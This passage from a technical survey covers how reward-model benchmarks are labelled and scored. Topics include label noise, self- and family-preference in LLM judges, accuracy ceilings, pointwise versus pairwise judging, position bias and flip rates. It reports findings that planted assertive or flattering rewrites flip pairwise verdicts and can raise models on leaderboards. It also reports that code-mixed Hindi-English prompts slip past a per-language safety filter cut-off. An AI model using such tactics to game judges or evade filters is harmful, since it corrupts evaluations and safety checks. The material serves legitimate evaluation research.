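Two details weaken the result. The annotators chose the five most important features from a list that combined GPT-4's features with five more from Claude 3 Opus, so their judgements were not fully independent of GPT-4's, which may have raised the agreement. GPT-4 also disagreed on 15% of the helpfulness pairs where all three people preferred the same answer, and differences in taste do not easily explain these errors.

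Zhou and colleagues also tried to find unreliable labels by having two other language models vote ten times each on every pair. When the votes were nearly unanimous, human annotators agreed with each other 79% of the time, compared with 66% when the votes were split. But giving these near-unanimous pairs more weight did not make the benchmark better at predicting best-of-N results. This may be because the weighting favours easy pairs, or because asking the same model again repeats its systematic mistakes.

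### Do LLM labellers favour their own writing?

A language model that favours its own writing will mislabel some pairs in which it wrote the worse answer. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's own answers may in fact be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the scores a model gives its own answers with "gold" judgements of the same answers, and counts only the difference as bias.

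Even in this comparison, confusion can look like bias. On a hard question, a judge may vote for its own wrong answer because it can't identify the right one, and it might have been equally likely to vote for another model's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with one from another model that was also inferior. If the judge is biased towards itself, its own answer should get more votes than the replacement.

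About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance when rechecked. On AlpacaEval prompts, for example, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average 37.6% chance of winning, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave the answers that replaced them. The remaining bias was larger for some judges, such as Gemma 2 9B at 22.9 points. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the three smallest models showed none, while the 32-billion-parameter model showed 11.9 points. This matters because benchmark developers usually choose large models as labellers.

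A judge may also favour answers from models in its own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four families of open models compare answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts. No judge evaluated its own answers. To separate bias from quality, the researchers held the answers fixed and changed the judge. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of its support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 points. All four families received more support from their own family's judge than from the others, by an average of 6.7 points.

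Comparing only a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families would have been misleading. That method would have put the Qwen judge's bias at 16 points and found none in the Yi judge, whose family's models wrote weaker answers. The lift also persisted when the researchers controlled for human verdicts on 248 items.

Familiarity explains part of the effect. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to the judge, per token, as text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, the measured effect shrank by 61%. Hiding the author's name can't remove this part, because the wording is still familiar to the judge.

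Labels that say who produced an answer can also bias LLM judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked judges to score selections rather than generated text, whose style could influence the result. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. They gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as another model's, whether or not the label was true.

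A developer should therefore hide which model wrote each answer and, where possible, choose a labeller from a model family that wrote none of them. RMB doesn't meet the second condition, since GPT-4 Turbo scored answers from models that included GPT-4o mini, which is in the same family. Anyone using RMB's labels should allow for some family bias, although the 6.7-point figure comes from four families of open models from 2024 and may not apply to GPT-4.

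LLM judges can also prefer longer answers, even more strongly than human voters do. In PPE, GPT-4o matched about 67% of all votes but only 50 to 53% of those in which people had chosen the shorter answer. Some drop is expected, because any judge that values detail will agree less often with votes for shorter answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 57 to 60% of those votes, so the choice of labeller matters here too.

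A judge choosing between two answers can be right by luck or for a trivial reason, so agreement on verdicts can hide bad reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' written criticisms with human annotators' and found that typically 20 to 30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Pro also measured how well the criticisms matched, so these figures themselves depend on an LLM judge. Still, someone who checks LLM labels should read the reasons as well as the verdicts.

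### Expert labels and mixed labelling

Human labels can be much better than anonymous votes if developers pay for expertise. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions labelled 40,476 pairs. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and code annotators needed experience as software engineers. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from "much better" to "much worse" and wrote a short justification. They could search the internet but not use LLM tools.

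The developers then kept the three ratings that agreed most and removed the pair if even these were far apart. The remaining ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The value is high partly because the developers had already removed the ratings that disagreed most, so two new annotators would probably agree less often.

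*Skywork-Reward-V2* combines human and LLM labels. Its developers needed training data for reward models, in far larger amounts than people could label, so they used people mainly to guide the language models:

1. Annotators verify a small set of pairs. They may consult search engines and LLMs, but must make the final decision themselves. The results are "gold" labels.
2. Several language models label other pairs, after reading similar pairs with gold labels as examples. They vote, and the results are "silver" labels.
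3. The developers train a reward model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones.
4. They look for new pairs that resemble the reward model's mistakes, label them, and repeat.

The fourth step retrieves the most similar pairs where the reward model is weakest. If the model gives the human-preferred answer a probability $p$ of 0.5 or less, the search retrieves eight similar pairs. Otherwise it retrieves $8(1-p)$, rounded up, which is four pairs at $p=0.6$ and one at $p=0.9$. The human work stops after eight rounds and about a million pairs. Two reward models then help filter tens of millions more pairs by checking whether the labels agree with their scores.

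Models trained on the two datasets got similar scores. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on the human labels scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult questions. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 82.6% and 73.4%. The first used about 40,000 pairs and the second 26 million, so careful human labels seem far more useful per pair, while mixed labelling makes up for this with quantity. The models differ too much in size and design to support a firmer conclusion.

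A benchmark needs only a few thousand items, which favours human labelling. Language models can propose labels and flag doubtful pairs, and people can check those pairs and a random sample of the rest. RewardBench 2 uses a more automated safeguard in its factuality subset, where two LLM judges have to agree on a label. Benchmark developers shouldn't copy Skywork's last step, which keeps the pairs on which a reward model already agrees with the label, because it would remove many of the items that current reward models get wrong.

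### The ceiling that wrong labels set

Suppose that a reward model picks the truly better answer with probability $a$, and that a fraction $e$ of the labels are wrong. Each item has two answers. The benchmark marks the reward model as correct in two cases:

- The reward model and the label are both right. If their errors are independent, this has probability $a(1-e)$.
- The reward model and the label are both wrong, so they pick the same worse answer. This has probability $(1-a)e$.

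The observed accuracy is the sum:

$$\text{observed accuracy}=a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

With $a=0.95$ and $e=0.15$, this gives $0.8075+0.0075=0.815$, or 81.5%. A perfect reward model, with $a=1$, would score 85%. The 15% error rate is realistic, since GPT-4 contradicted three unanimous people that often on RMB's helpfulness pairs.

Label errors also make reward models look more alike. Rearranging the formula gives $e+a(1-2e)$, so any true difference in accuracy is multiplied by $1-2e$. A true gap of 10 points shows up as 7 points with 15% label errors and as 5 points with 25%.

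A benchmark developer rarely knows $e$, but can estimate it from how often two people agree. If each errs independently at the same rate, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement}=(1-e)^2+e^2$$

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, give agreement rates of 76% for summaries and 73% for answers to general instructions, both from early work on RLHF. The next table applies the formula to these rates and to those of RMB's annotators:

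| Task | Human agreement | Implied error rate of one person | Score of a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 76% | 14% | 86% |
| General instructions | 73% | 16% | 84% |
| RMB, helpfulness | 70% | 18% | 82% |
| RMB, harmlessness | 86% | 8% | 92% |

The ceiling is higher than the agreement rate because a perfect reward model loses points only when the label is wrong, whereas two people can disagree when either one makes a mistake. So a reward model that scores 80% on labels with 76% human agreement is not necessarily exploiting a flaw in the benchmark. The calculation doesn't apply when annotators can also declare a tie, as in the study by Awuni and colleagues, where two researchers gave the same verdict on 66.5% of 400 items.

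More votes per item raise the ceiling. If three people each err 15% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them err:

$$3(0.15)^2(0.85)+(0.15)^3\approx 0.061$$

A perfect reward model would then score about 94%. In practice the gain is smaller, because people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult items.

Random label errors do less damage in training than in testing. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four training datasets, and in most cases the resulting reward models kept more than 90% of their peak accuracy. Training averages over many examples, so random errors partly cancel out and mainly make the reward model less confident. In a test set, flipping 30% of correct labels would lower a perfect reward model's score from 100% to 70%.

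### When the judge and the labeller make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that label errors are independent of the reward model's errors. This is often false. Let $m=1-a$ be the reward model's error rate, and let $c$ be the share of items on which both the reward model and the label are wrong. Then, whatever the relationship between the errors,

$$\text{observed accuracy}=1-m-e+2c$$

Independence means that $c=m\times e$, which gives back the earlier formula. The table keeps the label error rate at 15% and varies the overlap:

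| Reward model | True accuracy | Items on which both err | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| Errors independent of the labels | 95% | 0.75% | 81.5% |
| All its errors coincide with label errors | 95% | 5% | 90% |
| Makes exactly the same errors as the labeller | 85% | 15% | 100% |

The last of the four reward models gets the best score even though it is the worst. For example, if an LLM labeller always preferred longer answers, a reward model trained on its labels could learn the same bias and have every resulting mistake marked as correct.

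GPT-4 determined the labels of some Chat Hard items in RewardBench, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues argue gives an advantage to reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. RMB's results are less clear. GPT-4o, which is related to the labelling model, had the best overall score, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from another company, came first on helpfulness, so errors shared with the labelling model evidently don't decide every ranking.

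Errors can also overlap without shared bias, because some items are harder for both the labelers and the reward model. Suppose half the items are easy, and neither the labels nor the reward model are ever wrong on them. On the other half, 30% of the labels are wrong and the reward model errs 10% of the time. The overall error rates are still 15% for the labels and 5% for the reward model, but $c$ doubles from 0.75% to 1.5%, and the observed accuracy rises from 81.5% to 83%.

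Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that preference labels typically have this uneven kind of noise. They ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions, on five public datasets. It flagged 3.6% of the human labels in HelpSteer, 6.1% of the LLM labels in UltraFeedback and 47.8% of the human labels in SHP, a dataset based on Reddit posts. These figures are weak evidence that LLM labels are cleaner than human ones, because a model can easily learn a bias that a labeller applies consistently, and the bias may then produce few conflicts.

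A more direct test is to have people, or a language model from another family, relabel a few hundred items. If the ranking of the reward models changes by more than chance would explain, the ranking depends on the labeller.

### Whose preference counts

Two people can prefer different answers to the same prompt without either being wrong, although the discussion so far has treated every disagreement as an error. If 70% of users want a short answer and 30% want a long one, a reward model that has no information about the user can match at most 70% of their votes. More careful annotation won't raise that limit, because the model needs information about the user to exceed it.

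*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise an individual's preference. Its 2,830 pairs of answers cover arts and entertainment, lifestyle, and society. Each question comes from an existing dataset that also records the user's earlier questions and a list of points the user wants an answer to address. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers in each pair. It was given the list for the chosen answer and told to avoid those points in the rejected one.

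Five annotators then scored all the answers from 1 to 5. Chosen answers averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 in the three subject areas for how well they addressed the user's list, and rejected answers averaged between 1.44 and 1.49. Chosen answers averaged at least 4.89 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, and rejected answers averaged between 4.30 and 4.72. The rejected answers were therefore also somewhat worse in general, with a gap of 0.67 points in helpfulness on the society questions. These scores don't quite support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the answers differ only in how well they suit the user.

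That gap may help explain why reward models score well above 50% even though the main test doesn't show them the user's history. Ma and colleagues left the history out because most reward models have never trained on such material and did worse when they received it. They attribute the above-chance scores to overlap between what individual users want and what people want in general. The main results therefore show how well general preferences can substitute for personal ones, more than how well a reward model adapts to a known user.

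Gemini 3 Flash had the best result, 75.94% on lifestyle questions, and averaged about 75% over all pairs. It also wrote both answers in every pair, so a simple preference for its own writing wouldn't help it. It may still have an advantage in recognising how it responds to an instruction to leave something out. Five methods designed for personalisation, all built on a smaller language model, scored between 49% and 68%.

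The choice of voters matters for ordinary benchmarks too. PPE's votes reflect the tastes of people who visit Chatbot Arena, and a reward model that matches those tastes may suit schoolchildren or doctors less well. Removing disputed items doesn't solve this. HelpSteer3-Preference dropped pairs with strong disagreement, which removed careless ratings but also questions on which thoughtful people want different things. The remaining labels are more reliable, but they can't show how a reward model handles those questions.

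## Scoring answers one at a time or comparing them in pairs

On a labeled benchmark, a reward model can score each answer alone (pointwise) or choose between two answers shown together (pairwise). The method affects how much compute the test takes and sometimes which answer wins.

### The two procedures

A scalar reward model works pointwise:

1. Join the prompt and one answer into a single text, in the format the model was trained on.
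2. Run the model once and store the number it outputs.
3. Do the same for every other answer to that prompt.
4. Rank the answers by their numbers.

The order of the answers can't matter, because the model never sees them together. The same steps work for a DPO model's implicit reward.

A generative model can also score answers one at a time. The tester writes instructions with the criteria and a scale, such as 1 to 10, and adds the prompt and one answer. The model writes its reasons, if the tester wants them, and then a score. The tester starts a new conversation for each answer so that one answer can't influence the score of the next. Equal scores count as a tie.

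For pairwise judgement, the steps are different:

1. Write instructions that ask which answer is better, with a code for each answer and usually one for a tie.
2. Add the prompt and both answers, labelled A and B, and store the verdict.
3. Start a fresh conversation with the two answers swapped.
4. Translate the second verdict back to the original labels.
5. If the two verdicts agree, record the winner. If they don't, record a tie or use some other rule to decide.

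*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) uses one such rule. When the two orders don't settle a pair, the judge scores each answer separately from 1 to 5 and the higher score wins. In other mixed formats, a judge can read both answers together but give each its own score, or pick the best of four answers, as in RewardBench 2.

### What each format costs

Scoring N answers takes N calls to the model. Comparing every pair takes N(N−1)/2 calls, and twice that if the tester swaps the order.

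| Answers per prompt | Pointwise scores | Pairwise comparisons | Comparisons in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |
| 32 | 32 | 496 | 992 |

Each pairwise comparison takes more compute than scoring one answer, because the model has to read two answers. A knockout tournament among N answers needs only N−1 comparisons, or 31 for 32 answers, but the winner can depend on how the answers are paired if the judge's verdicts contradict each other.

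Comparing answers in pairs usually costs little for a benchmark that runs once. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared every pair among six answers to 650 questions, in both orders. They estimate that the resulting 19,500 verdicts would cost less than $7 with an inexpensive commercial model. The cost grows in RLHF training, which needs new verdicts for every batch. With 1,000 prompts and 16 answers to each, a batch would need 16,000 scores or 120,000 comparisons.

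### Ties and close answers

If a judge gives two answers 8 out of 10, the scores don't rank one above the other. A finer scale doesn't necessarily prevent such ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100.

The same study ran GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs in both formats. In 3,662 of them, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score even though the reference labels marked one as better. When GPT-5 compared those answers directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and reached 78.5% accuracy. Guessing would give about 50%, so GPT-5 could detect differences that its scores didn't show.

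A tester can use the probabilities behind the score to recover some of this information without comparing the answers. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 60% chance of scoring 7 and a 40% chance of scoring 8, and gives answer B a 60% chance of scoring 7 and a 40% chance of scoring 6. The answers tie if the tester uses the most probable score, which is 7 for both, but A wins by 7.4 to 6.6 if the tester uses the average.

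Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had LLM judges score RewardBench answers one at a time on a 9-point scale. They compared using each judge's most probable score with using the average of its possible scores, weighted by probability. The most probable scores tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. On those tied pairs, the average scores identified the better answer about 70% of the time. Using averages raised overall accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a 99-point scale, GPT-4o's most probable scores tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs.

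These judges gave their scores without written reasons. When a judge reasons first, it usually puts most of its probability on one score, so averaging over the possible scores adds little. Some commercial models don't provide their probabilities, but the tester can run the judge several times and average the scores instead.

But pairwise judgement isn't always more accurate. GPT-4o reached 90.5% on RewardBench by comparing answers and 88.0% by scoring them. Llama-3.1-8B did better by scoring them, reaching 79.3% against at most 76.8% when comparing them. Wang, Zhang and Choi think a judge has to be fairly capable to make use of a second answer.

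*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant overall difference between pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison. Many of the judges gave every reply the same score, which made their pointwise results useless. But Qwen 2.5 72B did vary its scores, and its coherence scores matched the labels better than its pairwise verdicts on coherence did (kappa of 0.35 versus 0.25).

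### Planted features and the 35% flip rate

A judge that notices small differences between answers may also notice ones that shouldn't count. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this by planting irrelevant features in answers from MT-Bench:

1. Have a judge evaluate two answers, and note which one loses.
2. Have another model, o3-mini, rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering. The rewrite must keep the same facts, including any mistakes.
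3. Have the judge evaluate the pair again, and count how often the rewritten answer now wins.

The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers and in about 9% when it scored them separately. The effects were similar for all three features and across judges, although the four open models ranged from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

Some of this gap could arise because scores are coarse. A judge that gave every answer 5 out of 7 would never flip, but it would be useless. A second experiment helps to answer this objection. It used 400 prompts, each with three formatting instructions such as "reply in exactly 3 paragraphs", and a program checked whether the answers complied. The researchers told the judges to consider only the formatting.

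When both answers followed every instruction and differed only in a planted feature, pointwise judges gave them the same score 85 to 93% of the time. Pairwise judges declared a tie only 2 to 7% of the time, although they were allowed to. The researchers then took an answer that broke some instructions and made it sound more assertive. Pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially when the answer had broken only one or two instructions. Pointwise accuracy barely changed, so the pointwise judges could still tell good answers from bad ones.

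The result has limits. Nobody established which MT-Bench answer was better after the rewrite, and some readers may prefer a more polite or confident answer. The study also left out GPT models, partly because of their strong position bias. A judge can check formatting rules without seeing a second answer, so this task suits pointwise scoring unusually well.

The GPT-5 result and the planted-feature result are compatible. A pairwise judge rarely declares a tie, so it nearly always finds some reason to prefer one answer. Comparing the answers can reveal that one is more correct, but when both are equally correct, the judge may choose based on something like tone. This also makes pairwise leaderboards easier to manipulate. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of three low-ranked models more assertive, those models rose considerably in the pairwise ranking and moved less in the pointwise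 one.

### Comparing scores across prompts

The winner of a pairwise comparison may still be a bad answer. Judging whether an answer is good enough therefore requires a score that means the same thing across prompts. Scalar models trained on pairs don't guarantee this, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt.

A generative judge with a written marking scheme should do better, but its marks can still be far off. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four judges marked 224 exam answers by high-school students. The best judge differed from an expert by at least two points on 26% of answers, and the worst did so on 49%. When a second person re-marked 50 of the answers, none of the marks differed by that much. The judges were more accurate on solutions written by language models. Gemini 3 Pro was off by two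 or more points on 13% of those, compared with 29% of the students' answers.

Small judges have a related problem with pass-or-fail decisions. They have to infer the threshold for passing, and they may use different thresholds for different answers. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) addresses this by adding pairwise examples to the training data, although the trained judge evaluates only one answer at a time.

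### Why language shifts the scores but not the ranking

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) studied how four LLM judges and four scalar reward models score the same answers in different languages. It used professionally translated RewardBench items, covering 23 languages in total. Both kinds of model scored each answer on its own.

The judges' average scores varied across languages by about half a point on a 5-point scale. Hindi and Hebrew got some of the highest scores, and Italian, French and Spanish some of the lowest. In general, languages with less text on the web got higher scores. The judges still ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one, often with over 90% accuracy.

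Both results can hold because ranking accuracy compares two answers in the same language, and a shift that raises both scores equally leaves their order unchanged. Here is an invented example in which Hindi adds half a point:

| Language | Chosen | Rejected | Difference | Answers above a cut-off of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 | Chosen only |
| Hindi | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 | Both |

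The ranking is correct in both languages, but in Hindi the bad answer passes the filter. In practice, when the researchers set one cut-off for all languages at the median score, the share of answers above it differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. One scalar model correctly ranked two answers to "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" in both English and Ukrainian, but the filter blocked the worse answer in English, where it scored −4.51, and let it through in Ukrainian, where it scored 3.57.

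A separate cut-off for each language would help, but users can get around it by mixing languages. When prompts had Hindi content inside an English wrapper, a language detector labelled 44% of them as English. The filter then applied the lower English cut-off to those prompts, and the share of accepted answers rose from 50% to 75%.

This study shows that ranking accuracy can't detect a shift in scores that affects both answers equally, so anyone who plans to use a cut-off should also measure how many answers pass it in each language. The study doesn't show that pairwise judges are free of language bias, because no model saw two answers together.

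### Swapping the order

Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. Testers measure it by running every pair in both orders and counting how often the winner changes.

The next table gives invented results for six items. The last column has scores that the same judge gave each answer separately.

| Item | Winner when the chosen answer is first | Winner when it is second | Scores, chosen / rejected |
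|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chosen | Chosen | 8 / 5 |
| 2 | Chosen | Chosen | 7 / 7 |
| 3 | Chosen | Chosen | 9 / 6 |
| 4 | Chosen | Rejected | 7 / 7 |
| 5 | Chosen | Rejected | 6 / 8 |
| 6 | Rejected | Rejected | 7 / 8 |

Plain accuracy is 5/6, or 83%, when the chosen answer comes first and 3/6, or 50%, when it comes second, for an average of 67%. The stricter measure counts an item only if the judge is right in both orders. Only items 1 to 3 meet that standard, so strict accuracy is 50%. On items 4 and 5 the judge picked whichever answer came first, so the flip rate is 33%.

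These numbers are related. If the judge never declares a tie, each flipped item is right in exactly one order, so

$$\text{average accuracy}=\text{strict accuracy}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{flip rate}$$

In the example, 50% plus half of 33% gives 67%. A judge that always picked the first answer would average 50% but have a strict accuracy of 0%. A judge that guessed independently each time would also average 50%, with a strict accuracy of 25%.

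Judges that compare answers in pairs can have a strong position bias. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on JudgeBench was 67.4% with the two answers in one order and 42.3% in the other.

They then trained their own judges, called J1, on 22,000 synthetic pairs. Some of the pairwise judges trained on both orders of each pair. One version earned a reward only when it was right in both orders, which cut its flip rate on PPE's automatically checked answers from 36.8% to 28.7%. The pointwise judges scored each answer separately from 0 to 10 and earned a reward when the better answer got the higher score.

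Whitehouse and colleagues put the inconsistency of their best pairwise judge at up to 20%, and the ties of the pointwise judge at as little as 9%. Those figures come from judges of different sizes, so a comparison within each size is fairer. The table uses the PPE results, and its last column is a calculation that gives half a point for each flip or tie:

| Judge | Strict accuracy | Flips or ties | Accuracy with half credit |
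|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, pairwise | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% |
| 8 billion parameters, pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |
| 70 billion parameters, pairwise | 61.2% | 21.9% | 72.2% |
| 70 billion parameters, pointwise | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% |

The pointwise judges have higher strict accuracy, but the formats are almost equal when flips and ties get half credit. The pointwise judges are undecided less often but wrong more often when they do decide. Readers should therefore check how a benchmark treats flips and ties before comparing scores. J1 itself reports strict accuracy on JudgeBench but accuracy in a single random order on RewardBench.

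Judges give inconsistent verdicts much more often when the answers are similar. Feng and colleagues built an easy set, in which six models of very different ability each wrote one answer, and a hard set, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones. For GPT-5-Chat, the rates were 14% and 44%. The hard set is closer to best-of-N and RLHF, where one policy writes all the answers, so a rate measured on easy pairs will underestimate how often verdicts are inconsistent in those settings.

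People were inconsistent too, on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. But different people judged the two orders, so these figures include ordinary disagreements between them.

Fixing the criteria in advance can make a judge's verdicts more consistent. When a judge wrote one marking scheme for each question and applied it to every pair, inconsistent verdicts fell by about 16%. Having several copies of a judge debate each other usually made the verdicts less consistent.

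### Repeating the run

A judge can also change its verdict when nothing in the input changes, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. To measure this, the tester runs the same pair many times in the same order and calculates

$$\text{flip rate}=1-\frac{\text{number of runs with the most common verdict}}{\text{number of runs}}$$

If 50 runs give 40 verdicts for A, eight for B and two ties, the flip rate is 20%.

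*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges 50 times on each of 29 tasks. The average flip rate was 13.6%. For each judge, eight tasks had a rate above 20%, and the highest was 56%. Rates above 50% are possible because a judge can also declare a tie. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so flips should be rarer on ordinary pairs.

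The study randomised the order of the answers between runs, so its flip rate can include position bias as well as random variation. Keeping the order fixed would separate the two. Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred "the first answer" on 72% of tasks, but this is weak evidence of position bias. GPT-4o-mini had written all the answers labelled A and GPT-4o had written all the answers labelled B, so the judge may have preferred its own writing.

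Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most probable next word, reduced the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining flips probably came from small numerical differences in how the provider's computers process each request. A zero temperature doesn't make a verdict more accurate, and it can hide that the judge was nearly undecided.

Another option is to run the judge several times and take the majority vote. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Matching it 95% of the time took 11 runs on average, but on the least stable tasks even 50 were not enough, because extra runs help slowly when the judge's verdicts are almost evenly split. If a judge picks A in 80% of runs, a majority of three runs picks A about 90% of the time. If it picks A in only 55% of runs, three runs raise the probability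 to 57% and eleven runs to 63%. Voting also recovers only the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

Scores also vary between runs. Yagubyan found that they typically varied by about 0.6 points on a 10-point scale, while the average gap between the two answers' scores was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. If one answer scores 8 and the other 9 in a single run, that is therefore weak evidence that the second is better.

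### Looking for cycles

Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking fits all three verdicts. In a knockout tournament, C wins if A and B meet first, but A wins if B and C meet first. Giving each answer its own score can't produce a cycle, because numbers always have an order.

To look for cycles, the tester needs at least three answers to each prompt:

1. Compare every pair in both orders.
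2. Combine the two verdicts on each pair into a win, a loss or a tie.
3. Check every group of three answers for contradictions.
4. Report the share of groups that contain one.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts two kinds of contradiction: cycles, and cases in which A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C don't tie. With GPT-4o as the judge, 11.7% of sets of four answers contained a contradiction, as did 24.3% of sets of five. The second figure is higher partly because a set of five contains ten groups of three, while a set of four contains only four. Rates are therefore comparable only between sets of the same size.

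Most of the contradictions involved ties, and contradictions of this kind aren't always mistakes. If A is slightly better than B, and B is slightly better than C, each difference may be too small to notice while the difference between A and C is clear. Position bias creates some of the ties, because the standard procedure records a tie whenever showing the two answers in the opposite order changes the verdict.

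Feng and colleagues instead count the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. Each question has 30 verdicts, from 15 pairs judged in both orders. On the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed an average of 4.1 changes per question. It gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs when the order changed, and each such pair needs at least one correction, so order accounts for at least 3.75 of the 4.1 changes. For GPT-5-Chat, it accounts for at least 6.5 of 6.7. Cycles added little beyond what the swap test had found, so the swap test is the better choice for a tester with time for only one.

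### Comparing verdicts with scores

The last consistency test runs the same judge in both formats and checks whether the pairwise winner also has the higher score. In the six-item example, the two formats conflict on items 2 and 5, so the conflict rate is 2/6, or 33%. On item 2, the judge preferred the chosen answer in both orders but gave the answers equal scores. On item 5, its verdicts in the two orders disagreed, which counts as a tie, but it gave the rejected answer a higher score.

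Wang, Song and colleagues found similar conflict rates in real judges using a 5-point scale. Llama-3.1-70B had conflicts on 23.3% of pairs, GPT-4o on 28.0% and Llama-3.2-3B on 36.7%. These rates include pairs that were tied in one format but had a winner in the other, so the formats may have picked opposite winners less often.

Their method, TrustJudge, changes how the tester reads the judge's output and requires no training. For scores, it uses a 100-point scale and averages over the judge's probabilities. For pairs, it adds up the probabilities of each verdict from both orders. Here is an invented example:

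| Verdict | A listed first | B listed first | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| B is better | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Tie | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The usual procedure would record a tie, since A wins in one order and B in the other. TrustJudge picks B because the judge was more confident when it chose B.

With this method, Llama-3.1-70B's verdicts became much more consistent. Its conflict rate fell from 23.3% to 14.9%, and the share of four-answer sets with a contradiction fell from 7.2% to 1.9%. Its pairwise accuracy rose only slightly, from 80.4% to 81.6%. This measure counts a tie as wrong whenever one answer is better, so even breaking ties at random would raise accuracy somewhat.

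When the two formats conflict, either could be right. Yagubyan argues that pairwise judges invent winners when the scores are nearly equal, and Tripathi and colleagues found that they do so when answers are equally good. In the GPT-5 experiment, however, pairwise verdicts on answers with tied scores were mostly correct. A tester can check the pairwise verdicts on the conflicting items against reliable labels. If only about half are correct, the judge is probably guessing or reacting to irrelevant features.

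### Choosing a format

Pointwise scoring is usually the practical choice for RLHF because there are so many answers to score. A scalar model needs the least compute, and its scores rarely tie. With a generative judge, weighting the possible scores by their probabilities or averaging the scores from several runs will break many of the ties.

Best-of-N selection can use both formats. With 32 answers, a developer could score them all, then compare each pair among the top four in both orders. That takes 32 scores and 12 comparisons, while comparing every pair among all 32 in both orders would take 992 comparisons. The pairwise stage is worth adding only if the judge compares close answers more accurately than it scores them, and smaller judges often don't.

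A filter that accepts or blocks single answers needs pointwise scores, and its developer should check the cut-off separately for each language and type of prompt. Pointwise scoring also suits criteria that an answer can meet on its own, such as following a formatting rule, although a program is better when it can check the criterion.

Pairwise judgement is most useful for comparing two policies on open-ended questions, where no fixed standard exists and the differences may be small. The tester should present each pair of answers in both orders, allow ties, and repeat any pair whose verdict changes. It also helps to check whether the winning policy wins mainly because its answers are longer or more assertive.

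A benchmark should test a reward model in the format in which it will be used. A judge's pairwise accuracy on RewardBench poorly predicts how well its pointwise scores will work in a filter. If the use isn't known in advance, the benchmark should report both pairwise accuracy with the flip rate and pointwise accuracy with the tie rate.

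## Calculating the benchmark score and its margin of error

The same reward model verdicts can give different overall scores, depending on how the tester groups the answers and averages the results. The score also has random error because a benchmark has a limited number of items.

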